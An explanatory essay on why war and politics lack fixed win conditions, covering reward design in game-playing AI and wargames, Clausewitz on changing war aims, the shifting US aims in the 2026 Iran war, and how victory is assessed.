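# Contested and shifting victory conditions in war and politics

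## What a win condition is and why AI needs one

A win condition is a rule, fixed before a contest starts, that determines which outcomes count as winning. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that leaves it no legal escape, and players and spectators can all see when it has happened. Wars often end without that kind of agreement. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. When the fighting stopped, Israeli troops stood on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal and had encircled Egypt's Third Army, and Israelis generally count the war as a military victory despite heavy losses. Egypt also counts it as a victory, and keeps 6 October, the day its army crossed the canal, as a public holiday. Egypt's claim has some basis, because President Anwar Sadat had wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had held since 1967, and by 1982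 Egypt had almost all of it back under a peace treaty.

The two countries are measuring different things. A political purpose is the outcome a government fights to bring about, which for Sadat was the return of Sinai. A military objective is what the government orders its armed forces to achieve to serve that purpose, such as crossing the canal and holding a strip of the far bank. A war aim is what a side says or decides it is fighting for at a given moment, and it may change.

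Military writers also sort decisions by level. At the tactical level, commanders decide how units fight a particular engagement, such as where to place a battery or when to pull back a platoon. At the strategic level, governments and their senior commanders decide what the war is for, what to spend on it and on what terms to stop. Most armed forces put an "operational" level, the planning of campaigns, in between. A battalion commander ordered to take a bridge by dawn has something close to a win condition, but the government has nobody above it to set one.

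### From win condition to training signal

The best-known game-playing AI systems learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a total score. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives the standard description. At each step, the program receives the current state of the game, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*, according to its policy, π(*a*|*s*), which is the probability of choosing each action in each state. The game then moves to a new state and the program receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards.

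The simplest reward in chess is zero after every move except the last, which brings +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The sum of rewards is therefore the result of the game, and its expected value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The only human judgement in this reward is the rule about checkmate. Nobody has to specify that a queen is worth more than a pawn, because the program learns what is valuable from which games it wins.

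Learning this way takes an enormous number of games, which simulators and self-play can supply. A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each move, so a whole game takes a moment and a loss does no harm. In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, began with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned from each game what had led to a win. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of chess and of shogi, a Japanese relative, and mastered both over 68 million games against itself, according to The Register's *Checkmate* (2017). In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 28 games and lost none.

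Later systems relaxed parts of this approach. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of how a game unfolds and used it to plan, though the game still supplied the score. For Dota 2, a team video game lasting about 45 minutes, OpenAI's designers thought a reward for winning alone would come too rarely. Goodman and colleagues recount that people who knew the game well wrote a reward that also gave credit for things like collecting resources. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top rank only when its training started from records of human play. But matches in both games still ended with a winner that the software could identify, so the designers could use the result to check whether their additions had helped.

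A clear win condition does not guarantee good play. Mathematicians have completely solved Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. Yet Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* reports that AlphaZero-style self-play can become competitive at Nim and still miss the best moves. The dispute about strategy is over whether a fixed win condition is necessary, and no one in it has to claim that one is sufficient.

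### Four ways to lack one

A win condition can be vague. President George W. Bush told Congress in September 2001 that the war on terror would go on until every terrorist group of global reach had been defeated. He did not say how weak a group had to be to count as defeated.

It can change midway. In 1950 the American-led United Nations force in Korea set out to drive North Korean troops back over the 38th parallel. Having done so, it tried to unify the country, and after China intervened it settled for a line close to the old one. (The 2026 Iran war is a recent case of shifting aims.)

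People can dispute a win condition with their own side as well as with their opponents. British politicians who had all campaigned to leave the European Union argued for years after the 2016 referendum about whether staying in its single market would count as leaving.

Finally, the outcome may be unobservable. NATO threatened retaliation to keep the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe. No attack came, which could mean either that the threat worked or that Moscow had never meant to attack.

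These four failures, which can all occur in one war, damage a training signal in different ways. If the aim is vague, programmers can't write a scoring rule. If it changes, a policy trained on the old rule will still be optimized for the old goal. If it is disputed, there are several scoring rules and no agreed way to choose among them. If it is unobservable, there may be a good rule, but nobody can apply it because they can't check the fact it depends on.

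### An early warning from wargaming

Goodman and colleagues asked whether the methods behind AlphaZero and AlphaStar would carry over to military wargames. They compared wargames with the usual AI benchmarks on fourteen features, including the win condition. Chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 all end in a plain win or loss, apart from draws. In a wargame, the two sides may have different win conditions, a side may have several objectives at once (such as taking a town while keeping casualties and costs down), and the objectives may change during a campaign.

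Designers often handle multiple aims by turning them into victory points, as the commercial land-combat game Flashpoint Campaigns does. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum, so the program's behaviour depends on the weights. If a bridge earns 100 points and each lost tank subtracts one, a program that maximises points will give up 99 tanks for the bridge, which no real commander would do. Goodman and colleagues warn that a badly balanced scale can produce such implausible behaviour and can steer the program away from strategies the designer had not thought of. Points awarded during the game can also mislead, since a good plan may require losses now for a better position later. The researchers also note that human players tend to gamble everything on the last turn, because the game ends before the enemy can exploit their exposed position. They think AI players are especially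 prone to this unless the designer specifies the reward carefully.

They were more pessimistic about changing objectives. A player advancing on a strategic location may be ordered to fall back and reinforce another front, which drastically changes the reward. None of the benchmark games they considered included such a change. Designers normally train a deep reinforcement learning system, which uses large neural networks, for one specific objective, and the study expected that transferring its skill to another objective would remain a research problem for some time. It suggested including the possible objectives in training, but this helps only with objectives that somebody thought to list beforehand. It also suggested using programs that search ahead in a simulator, which should adapt more easily than programs that rely on a trained policy alone. Asymmetry also makes self-play harder, because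 a policy learned for one side is a poor stand-in for an enemy with different forces and goals.

The study describes these difficulties from an engineer's perspective and offers partial solutions for wargames, where people still write the scenario and the scoring. It distinguishes "tactical" from "strategic" decisions, but uses "strategic" to mean high-level orders to units, such as those a Flashpoint player gives before watching 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting. Most of these decisions fall below the strategic level as the military defines it, and the scenario already sets the political purpose.

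Military readers have drawn different lessons from the same games. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, observe that competitive games usually have fixed rules and defined parameters, which makes it hard to translate success in them to real operations. They still regard the games as a strong foundation and are themselves building reinforcement learning systems for wargames. They also report that China's People's Liberation Army saw AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming.

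### The argument and its two readings

Put generally, the case against reading strategic ability off game results has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems became superhuman at games by optimising a fixed win condition that a computer could score automatically.
2. War and politics have no such win condition.
3. Reward-driven learning needs one.

Therefore superhuman results in games do not predict superhuman strategy in war and politics.

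The conclusion concerns only what game results are evidence for, so it would still stand if an AI system became an outstanding strategist by some other route. The premise about war and politics is very broad as worded, since elections have legal winners and many political contests are general-sum, meaning that both sides can gain or both can lose.

On the strong reading of the claim that AI needs a win condition, the lack of one blocks learning in principle. A reward has to measure something, and if there is no fact about who is winning, more computing power only makes the system better at optimising the wrong number. On the weak reading, the obstacle lies in present methods, which need an automatic score, millions of trials that are easy to run and a fixed target. A single system that learned good strategy from an objective its trainers had to estimate or revise would refute the strong reading.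 The weak reading could be true now and become false within a few years if methods improve.

Anyone who defends the strong reading also has to account for human strategists. Statesmen and generals have no win condition either, yet historians rank them, and some of them seem to learn. One possible reply is that these rankings mean little. The political scientist Richard Betts raised the possibility in 2000 that strategy is an illusion, in the sense that no reliable method exists for assessing skill at it. If so, "superhuman strategist" has no clear meaning, whether applied to a machine or a person. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, answer that researchers can objectively evaluate at least one critical component of competence in foreign policy, which they call relative foresight. That would provide a partial test of "superhuman", though a test of one component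 is much less than a win condition for the whole.

### Who argues in this direction

No author quoted here defends the three-premise argument in exactly that form, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose largest effects will take decades. Its passages on games, which the AI Futures Project's critique *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length, contain two separate claims.

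AlphaZero could teach itself chess from little more than the rules because it could play without risk of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say progress has not followed that pattern in consequential applications that are hard to simulate and in which mistakes do serious harm. Their example is the self-driving car, which developers also improved by repeatedly collecting new data, but over more than two decades rather than the hours AlphaZero needed. Knowledge about societies may be even harder to gain, because it can require experiments on people and institutions.

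The other claim is about how much room AI has to outperform people. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, list chess under "computational limits" because people play it imperfectly for lack of calculating power, which a machine can supply. The slides add that "most tasks aren't like chess". The essay argues that in many other tasks, chance limits performance and trained people are already close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

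Neither claim depends on a missing win condition. An election forecast has a definite right answer, and they still expected little superhuman advantage there. The claims support the conclusion and give reasons to doubt that games are representative, but they leave the premise that reward-driven learning needs a fixed win condition largely unaddressed. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, so the slow progress of self-driving reflects how much data current systems need, and that need could fall. It also sees no reason why the limit set by chance should be exactly at the level of today's best humans, given that forecasting has improved since the 1980s. These replies concern data and room for improvement, and this part of the exchange does not address where a strategist's objective would come from.

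The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that must accompany it, either of which may be missing in war. Their earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) sets out the reasoning. It defines prediction as filling in missing information, and judgement as specifying payoffs, which means deciding what is worth having and how much of one thing to give up for another.

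Textbook decision theory shows the division well. A decision-maker picks the action *x* that maximises

Σ *p*(θ) · *u*(*x*, θ),

where θ runs over the possible states of the world, *p*(θ) is the probability of each, and *u*(*x*, θ) is the payoff from taking that action in that state. Prediction improves *p*. Judgement supplies *u*, and a better *p* will not produce one. In Go the rulebook contains *u*, which is why Goldfarb and Lindsay can describe the defeat of human Go champions as a triumph of prediction. In war, they write, the supreme act of judgement is to define the payoffs, by setting objectives and also limits such as rules of engagement. They think AI is of little help with that, because it turns on political preferences and moral values.

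They sort military work by how hard the judgement is and how plentiful the data are:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Both conditions are bad in strategy, so a shortage of data would hold machines back there even if everybody agreed on the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that, given enough good data, a computer may optimise a stated payoff function better than a human, which fits the premise about games. But they deny that war supplies such a function ready-made. They are discussing machine learning as a tool for prediction, which they expressly separate from any attempt to match or surpass the human mind. Their case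 is therefore closer to the weak reading, although their remark that machines do not understand why a prediction matters would move it towards the strong one if it held for every future system. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, similarly argues that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but that leaders cannot rely on it for judgement.

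Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem by pursuing aims that nobody anticipated, corrupting the data, or attacking the political agreement that holds the other side together. Unlike an opponent in war, a losing chess player cannot try to change what the game is about.

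## Clausewitz on war aims that are political and change

War aims can change because they come from outside the fighting. The standard form of this idea comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon. His unfinished treatise *On War*, which his widow began to publish in 1832, defines war as violence intended to make an opponent do our will. Politics determines what we want the opponent to do, so nobody can tell from the battles alone whether a war has succeeded.

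Clausewitz distinguishes the political purpose of a war (*Zweck*) from its military objective (*Ziel*). Sometimes the two coincide, as when a government wants a province and its army conquers it. But often an army cannot seize what the government wants, such as a change in a neighbour's policy. Commanders then need what Clausewitz calls an equivalent, something they can take or destroy to make the enemy accept the desired peace. The equivalent may have to be much larger than the purpose. For example, an army might have to threaten a capital to get a trade treaty changed. Whoever chooses the equivalent has to guess what will persuade the enemy, and can guess wrong even if the army carries out its orders perfectly.

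### War in the abstract and real war

Clausewitz begins with war as a pure idea, a duel between two wrestlers, and argues that logic would push both to extremes. Each must use all his force, because a fighter who holds back will lose to one who doesn't. Each must try to disarm the other completely, because an armed enemy may still win. And each must match the other's effort, so both efforts keep rising. In such a war the political purpose would not affect what each side had to do, since a side that had disarmed its enemy could impose whatever it liked. Disarming the enemy would be a kind of win condition, the same for both sides and for every war.

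Real wars would follow this logic only if they met three conditions. The war would have to be unconnected with the earlier history of the two states. It would have to consist of a single decision, or of several simultaneous ones. And its result would have to be complete in itself, with no political aftermath for either side to consider beforehand. Chess comes close to meeting these conditions, because every game starts from the same position and checkmate has no aftermath.

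War meets none of the three conditions. States know each other in advance and judge one another by past conduct. They cannot use all their territory, population and alliances at once, so they hold back and wait to see how the first battles go. Even the result of a war is not always final, because the loser may see defeat as a temporary evil that later politics can repair. France lost Alsace and much of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and regained them after the First World War.

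Once the pull towards extremes weakens, the political purpose returns as the standard for both the military objective and the amount of effort. The less a state demands, the less its enemy is likely to resist, and the less it values its own demand, the more easily it will give it up. Wars can therefore range from extermination down to one army merely keeping watch on another. Book VIII, the last of the treatise, applies this to planning and accepts wars with limited aims, such as occupying a strip of frontier to keep or to trade away at the peace table. (Nuclear weapons gave governments a further reason to limit wars after 1945.)

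Clausewitz argues that the same purpose can matter quite differently to two peoples, or to one people at different times. Where two states already hate each other, a trifling quarrel can set off what he calls "a perfect explosion."

### When peace is worth making

In the second chapter of Book I, Clausewitz turns this into a rule for when to stop fighting. The value of the purpose determines how much a state should sacrifice for it and for how long. When the sacrifice exceeds that value, the state should give up the purpose and make peace. A state that could still fight may therefore have good reason to stop, either because victory has become improbable or because it would require too great a sacrifice.

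In modern notation, a government should fight on only while

Δ*p* · *V* > *C*,

where *V* is the value of the purpose, Δ*p* is the amount by which further fighting raises the chance of achieving it, and *C* is the further cost. If the purpose is worth 100 and another season of war raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, that season is worth fighting at a cost of 8 but not at a cost of 12. Clausewitz wrote no such formula. He also observed that the effort already spent weighs on the decision to make peace, whereas an economist would tell the government to ignore it.

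Each side has its own *V*. A weaker state that cares far more about the issue can keep fighting after a stronger one decides the war isn't worth it, and the stronger one may then settle even though its army is undefeated.

### How fighting changes the aims

Every term in the rule can change during a war. Costs turn out higher or lower than the government expected. Battles reveal how strong the enemy is, which changes the prospects. Passions shift too, since casualties can make a people want revenge or tire of the war. The government raises, lowers or replaces its demands in response. The enemy does the same, and its actions may create a stake that neither side had when the war began.

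Clausewitz writes in the second chapter that events and their likely consequences can greatly alter the original purposes and eventually change them entirely. In the first chapter he says that the political purpose is no tyrant and has to adapt to the means available, although it remains the first consideration.

Some of these shifts are compatible with a stable goal. A government that lowers its demands because the enemy has proved stronger may still want what it wanted before. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, only its predictions have changed. A chess program with fixed payoffs likewise lowers its aim when it plays for a draw because it can no longer win. But if bombing makes a public value revenge when it did not before, the payoffs themselves have changed. Public statements rarely reveal which kind of change has taken place, so a record of changing war aims is weaker evidence against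 a fixed objective than it first appears.

### A clear purpose that stays open to revision

In Book VIII, Clausewitz writes that no one in his senses ought to start a war without being clear what he intends to achieve by it and how he intends to conduct it. Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), an essay on the American campaign against Iran, quotes the passage as a standard that the campaign failed to meet. This requirement seems to conflict with Clausewitz's view that a war may entirely change the purpose for which it is fought.

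Clausewitz died in 1831 before he had finished revising the book, and according to a note among his papers, only the first chapter was complete. That may explain some of its inconsistencies, but this one can be explained without it, because the demand for clarity applies to the decision to begin a war. A government needs a definite purpose at that moment to choose its forces and to know what would count as enough. It also needs that initial clarity to revise the purpose rationally later, because it cannot judge that a purpose no longer justifies the effort if it never decided what the purpose was or what it was worth.

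When a government changes its aims, an outside observer can therefore check whether it learned anything between the old aim and the new one, and whether it adjusted its means to fit. If it did neither, it probably never had a settled purpose to revise.

### The American war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within hours. Evans (2026), in *Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?*, finds three purposes in President Donald Trump's statements that day: removing imminent threats to Americans, freedom for the Iranian people and, in effect, regime change. On 2 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a narrower list of military aims, which were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. Hours later Trump gave his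 own list, which added ending Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

On 6 March Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the same day that Iran would have met this demand once the president determined that it could no longer threaten the United States. The next day Trump said that Iran had already surrendered, because its president had apologised to neighbouring countries for missile strikes. But by 11 March, with markets unsettled and his poll numbers falling, Trump sounded willing to accept one hard-line ayatollah in place of another, Madhani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump's flip-flopping gives juice to critics*.

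The United States then reduced its aims further. On 20 March, while still bombing Iran, it lifted some oil sanctions on the country to steady energy prices. By Evans's figures, this gave the Iranian government about $14 billion. The missile aim had been to destroy the whole programme, but by 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio was describing it as a significant reduction in launchers. Trump said that regime change had already happened because so many of Iran's leaders were dead. He agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. The White House then said that "from day one" the aims had only been to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry.

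By then, reopening the Strait of Hormuz had also become an aim. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait before the war, and Iran had largely closed it. Scribner (2026), in *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes*, dates the change to April, when Trump declared the military phase a success but made reopening the strait a condition for ending the war. ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) points out that reopening it was not among his original objectives, because the strait was open to everyone when the war began.

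On 17 June the two governments signed a one-page memorandum of understanding, agreeing to stop fighting at once, reopen the strait and negotiate for 60 days towards a final nuclear deal. Both claimed victory. Trump said that the agreement achieved everything the United States had set out to do, "and much more". Quillette's *State of Failure* (2026) reports that Iran's leaders boasted that they had left their enemies no path except defeat and surrender. It adds that important details of the memorandum remained unclear.

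Within ten days the two sides were attacking each other again (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). In early July Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait, American forces struck back, and on 8 July Trump said of dealing with Iran's leaders that "it's over". Two days later he notified Congress that operations had resumed, in a letter describing the new strikes as defensive and limited (Small Wars Journal, 2026). On 19 August he announced a campaign of economic warfare, built around a naval blockade. In early September Vice President JD Vance said the confrontation was not really a war. By then it had cost the United States more than $37.5 billion, and 18 American service members had died (Hopper, *Trump Can Escalate the Iran War*, 2026).

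Nakhoul and Irish (2026) write in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that the Republicans' losses in November's midterm elections, along with an electoral setback for Israel's prime minister, emboldened Iran's leaders to demand more in exchange for peace and to insist that Washington move first. Vance said the war was the reason the Republicans had lost, according to Croucher (2026) in *Trump says no Iran deal*. Trump called the losses a "negligible price" for confronting Iran, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Says U.S. Could Act Soon or Wait on Renewed Iran Strikes* (2026).

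The war had not ended by 5 December. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer wanted an agreement and that replacing Iran's leaders was not an objective, though he would not object to it. A few days earlier he had told American troops that victory was near and would come more or less whenever he wanted it. In the same week the head of Iran's judiciary said that Iran had permanently expelled American forces from the Persian Gulf. *Trump* (Benari, 2026) reports both claims.

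CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reported that the American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels and that Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The American military said that the strait was free of mines and that it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf in recent months, while Iran reported daily that ships were hitting mines. Independent monitors were struggling to verify the Iranian reports.

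### Incoherence or adjustment

Evans, who founded the national security website War on the Rocks, regards the sequence as evidence that the United States never had a political purpose. In his view, Hegseth listed military objectives that served no political aim, and a count of destroyed launchers does not show what Iran is supposed to do differently. He accepts that aims may change during a war, but argues that a government unable to state its aims consistently in the opening days never had control of the war.

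The Just Security essay explains how this affected the war in practice. Each aim required different forces and targets. Regime change required a way to install and protect a successor government, but the operation had no ground component. Denying Iran a bomb required dealing with a stockpile of enriched uranium whose size and location international inspectors could not verify. The available forces were well suited only to weakening Iran's military. Because Washington did not choose among these aims, it spread its effort over targets that were each important but were not decisive together. Sachs (2026), in *To Win a War, Know What You're Fighting For*, adds that the goals could conflict. For instance, a government that expects its attacker to overthrow it has little reason to sign a nuclear agreement with that attacker.

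The administration's defenders see more method in its war aims. Green, in *The signal and the noise*, a column for the Washington Examiner, argues that the administration was precise about its minimum goals, neutralising the nuclear programme and the missiles, and vague only about its maximum ones. Green suggests it was vague because Israel hopes a successor regime would be an ally, while the Gulf monarchies fear a revived Iran as a competitor. Providence (2026) argued in March that the administration used "regime change" to mean only a government less hostile to the United States, which a limited war might produce. Katulis (2026), in *A protracted Iran war multiplies risks for Trump*, thought the mixed messages were deliberate.

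Even sympathetic accounts include reservations. Green ends by asking Trump to say what winning means. A scholar of Trump's grand strategy told War on the Rocks that Trump sees flexibility as a bargaining advantage, but that it can become a strategic problem once a war starts. Lin-Greenberg (2026), in *The ambiguity spiral in Iran*, concludes that American ambiguity did more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's welcome turn on Tehran* (2026) argues instead that Trump's mistake was agreeing to a ceasefire after only 38 days.

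Washington's aims in the opening week seem incoherent. It stated three purposes on 28 February, but learned nothing between statements that would explain the changes. Under Leavitt's definition of surrender, the president would decide whether the war was won, so nothing Iran did could have shown that the United States had failed.

The later reductions fit Clausewitz better. Khamenei's son Mojtaba quickly succeeded him and Iranian nationalism grew, which made regime change less likely. Settling for fewer launchers instead of none is the kind of retreat that should follow as a war's losses and expense grow. Scribner also finds one constant, Trump's insistence that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. According to Just Security, even that aim had softened from eliminating Iran's capability to securing an agreement that constrained it. The White House weakened the case that it had revised its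 aims sensibly when it claimed that its April list had been the list from the start.

Reopening the strait fits neither description well. It was a reasonable response to the closure, but success would only return the United States to where it stood in February. According to *What the Iran War Vindicates about Clausewitz* (2026), Clausewitz's most neglected warning is about military means that begin to dictate policy. The warning is relevant because reopening the strait became an aim only as a result of the war.

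The June memorandum was ambiguous enough that each government could tell its public it had won, which probably made it easier to sign. The ambiguity may also have made the agreement end sooner, because it left the two sides so much to dispute.

Iran's purpose may have been stable while its demands changed with its prospects, as Clausewitz would expect. According to Just Security, Tehran aimed throughout to resist, impose costs and negotiate from strength. But by August it was asking for reparations and an American military withdrawal, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *Trump weighs declaring ‘victory’ in Iran war even without nuclear deal*, and in November it increased its demands again.

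### Wars that may not be instruments of policy

All of this assumes that people fight wars as a means to an end. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld denied that this is generally true in *The Transformation of War* (1991). In his account, war waged by governments, through armies, on behalf of peoples is fairly recent, and guerrillas and militias were already displacing it. People have also fought for religion, for justice and for the survival of their community. When survival is at stake, van Creveld argued, it makes little sense to call war an instrument, because nobody is weighing the losses against the gains. Some men fight because they find fighting itself attractive.

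The British historian John Keegan opened *A History of Warfare* (1993) by rejecting Clausewitz's best-known claim, that war continues politics by other means. Keegan wrote that war is thousands of years older than the state and is often an expression of culture. The Mamluks, the soldier caste that ruled Egypt, clung to fighting on horseback with swords after firearms had made it a losing way to fight, because it was part of who they were.

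Clausewitz's defenders reply that his word *Politik* covers politics as well as policy, and that tribes and militias have politics too. Book VIII discusses Tartar hordes, ancient republics and feudal lords. The defenders also think van Creveld attacked the wrong trinity. At the end of the first chapter, Clausewitz describes war as a mixture of violence and hatred, chance, and subordination to policy. He then connects these mainly with the people, the army and the government respectively. Edward Villacres and Christopher Bassford argued in 1995 that the three forces are the real trinity. An insurgency may lack a government and a regular army, but it still has hatred, chance and some purpose.

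Other readers of the passage give policy a smaller role. Andreas Herberg-Rothe, in *Clausewitz's Puzzle* (2007), treats the trinity as the centre of the theory. If policy is one of three forces, leaders may gain or lose political control of a war, and passion or chance can overwhelm that control. This reading is easier to reconcile with Keegan's examples than the wide definition of politics is. If every motive counts as political, the claim that war serves politics no longer rules anything out.

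A narrower version of Clausewitz's view still holds where leaders can choose between fighting on and settling, because it then makes sense to ask what they want and what losses they would accept to get it. Of van Creveld's examples, a community that fights for its existence has an unusually clear win condition, but no level of loss would make it give up. Men who fight for honour or for the love of fighting may have no win condition at all. In Just Security's assessment, Iran's leaders appear to have seen this war as existential, at least after the killing of Khamenei. That would help to explain why nine months of losses and a blockade had not brought them to accept Washington's terms.

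## Winning battles while losing wars

After the Vietnam War, the American colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be so, but it was irrelevant. Bartholomees retells the exchange in *Theory of Victory* (2008) to argue that success in battles and campaigns can help win a war but is not enough by itself.

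### Who decides that a war was won

Bartholomees, a historian at the US Army War College, holds that victory in war is an assessment, not a fact. Casualties and captured ground ultimately matter because they affect how people see the outcome. Battles are fairly easy to assess because soldiers broadly agree on what to count. Assessing a whole war means judging the political situation it leaves behind, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

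One side's win therefore doesn't have to mean the other's loss, as it does in chess. Saddam Hussein claimed to have won the 1991 Gulf War, even though an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait. Once the coalition had intervened, his aim was to keep his regime, and he kept it. Bartholomees treats the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel in the same way. Even a doubtful belief about who won can change what happens next. Bartholomees says Sadat could make peace with Israel because he could persuade Egyptians that they had won.

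Bartholomees thinks the useful question is whose opinion about who won matters, since everyone can have one. For an American war, he ranks the public first, then political and military elites, then allies, then everyone else. If the losing side admits defeat, the question of who won is mostly settled. Otherwise it can stay open for decades, and even an accepted verdict may change. The First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918, but most people now regard it as a military success that left the underlying disputes unsettled and made some worse.

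Bartholomees also judges victory on two scales. Achievement is how much of its strategy a side carried out, on the battlefield and in immediate political terms. Decisiveness is how far the war resolved the underlying political dispute. A side can do well on the first and badly on the second. William Martel's *Victory in War* (2007), on which Bartholomees builds, has a fuller typology that distinguishes tactical victory, victory that achieves a war's political and military aims, and grand strategic victory, which reshapes the international order. Martel also considers how much the war changed the status quo, how far the country had to mobilise, and what obligations the winner took on afterwards. By these standards, the coalition's success against Iraq in 1991 was large on the battlefield but modest in its effects. It restored Kuwait's government and left American aircraft patrolling Iraqi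 skies for the next twelve years.

Victory depends partly on facts, so the claim that it is only an assessment goes a little too far. Whether Egypt got Sinai back is a fact. Bartholomees's own definition of strategic victory requires that the result last and resolve the underlying issues, and a public celebrating a victory can be wrong about both. War has no agreed rule for combining such facts into a verdict, which is what a win condition would provide.

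### Keeping score and judging by expectation

In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney describe two ways people judge who won. They call the first scorekeeping, in which people compare what each side actually gained and lost. They call the second match-fixing, in which prior beliefs, a few vivid events and pressure from leaders or the media skew the verdict.

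The Foreign Policy Research Institute's notice of the book *Failing to Win* gives two examples. In May 1975, 41 American servicemen died in a botched attempt to rescue the crew of the merchant ship Mayaguez, yet Americans saw the operation as a triumph. They saw the 1992–1994 intervention in Somalia as a disaster, although it saved thousands of lives. *Essence of Victory*, an earlier article by the two researchers who wrote the book, looked at the Cuban missile crisis and found that people used few objective criteria to decide who had won. The terms of the settlement could matter less than the experience of the crisis and how governments presented it.

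The Tet Offensive is a well-known case. At the end of January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday, North Vietnamese troops and the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas of the South, attacked more than a hundred towns and cities across South Vietnam. They hoped to set off a popular uprising, but it did not happen. By the usual military measures they were beaten, since they lost tens of thousands of fighters and held almost none of what they had seized.

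The political effect was the opposite. Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) calls Tet a major strategic defeat for the United States and the turning point of the war. President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again, and Washington refused a request for some 200,000 more troops, the first such request it had turned down. Johnson and Tierney's *The Wars of Perception* says that the United States began to withdraw because of a "supposed disaster".

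Expectations explain much of the gap. Shortly before the attack, the American commander, William Westmoreland, had said the enemy's hopes were bankrupt. According to American Heritage, the military had been assuring the public that the war was winding down towards an American victory. After these assurances, fighting in the streets of Saigon looked like failure even when the attackers lost.

The historian Moise disputes both halves of this story. In his account, the communist defeat was serious but less devastating than people often claim, American casualties were higher, and the intense fighting went on for many months. The American media did not conclude that the United States had suffered a military defeat, and the president did not give up after Tet. He sent more ground troops, stepped up the bombing and kept trying to win. If Moise is right, even the result on the battlefield is less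 settled than Bartholomees's distinction between easy tactical and hard strategic assessments would suggest, and the United States moved more slowly from Tet to withdrawal than the familiar story implies.

The public was not obviously mistaken, either. Officials had said that the enemy was nearly finished, and an attack on that scale was good evidence that they were wrong, however many of the attackers died. It was sensible to then expect a longer and harder war. Judging a battle against expectations is a bias when deciding who won it, but much less so when deciding whether the war is worth continuing. North Vietnam took the South in 1975, and Tilford, in *Who Won the Vietnam War and Why It Matters*, treats the flag over Ho Chi Minh City as the starkest evidence of who won.

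### How often the stronger side fails

Four studies are central to the claim that superior force often fails to bring victory. Mack's article started the modern debate. Arreguín-Toft quantified the claim in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), and Lyall and Wilson did the same for guerrilla wars in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009). In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan examined whether the result depends on what the stronger side wants. The University of Georgia published an account of her findings.

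| Study | Cases | When the strong side succeeds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mack | Named wars after 1945, such as Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam | No formal coding; it fails if it withdraws and its opponents gain their objectives | An argument from cases, without percentages |
| Arreguín-Toft | 197 wars, 1800–1998, with a power gap of at least 5 to 1 | It wins outright; stalemates and unfinished wars count against it | The weak side prevailed in nearly 30% |
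| Lyall and Wilson | 286 insurgencies, 1800–2005 | It destroys the insurgents or ends the war without political concessions | Great powers won 81% before the First World War and 40% after it |
| Sullivan | 122 wars and interventions since 1945 by five major powers against weaker opponents | It attains its main political objective | Success depends heavily on the type of aim |

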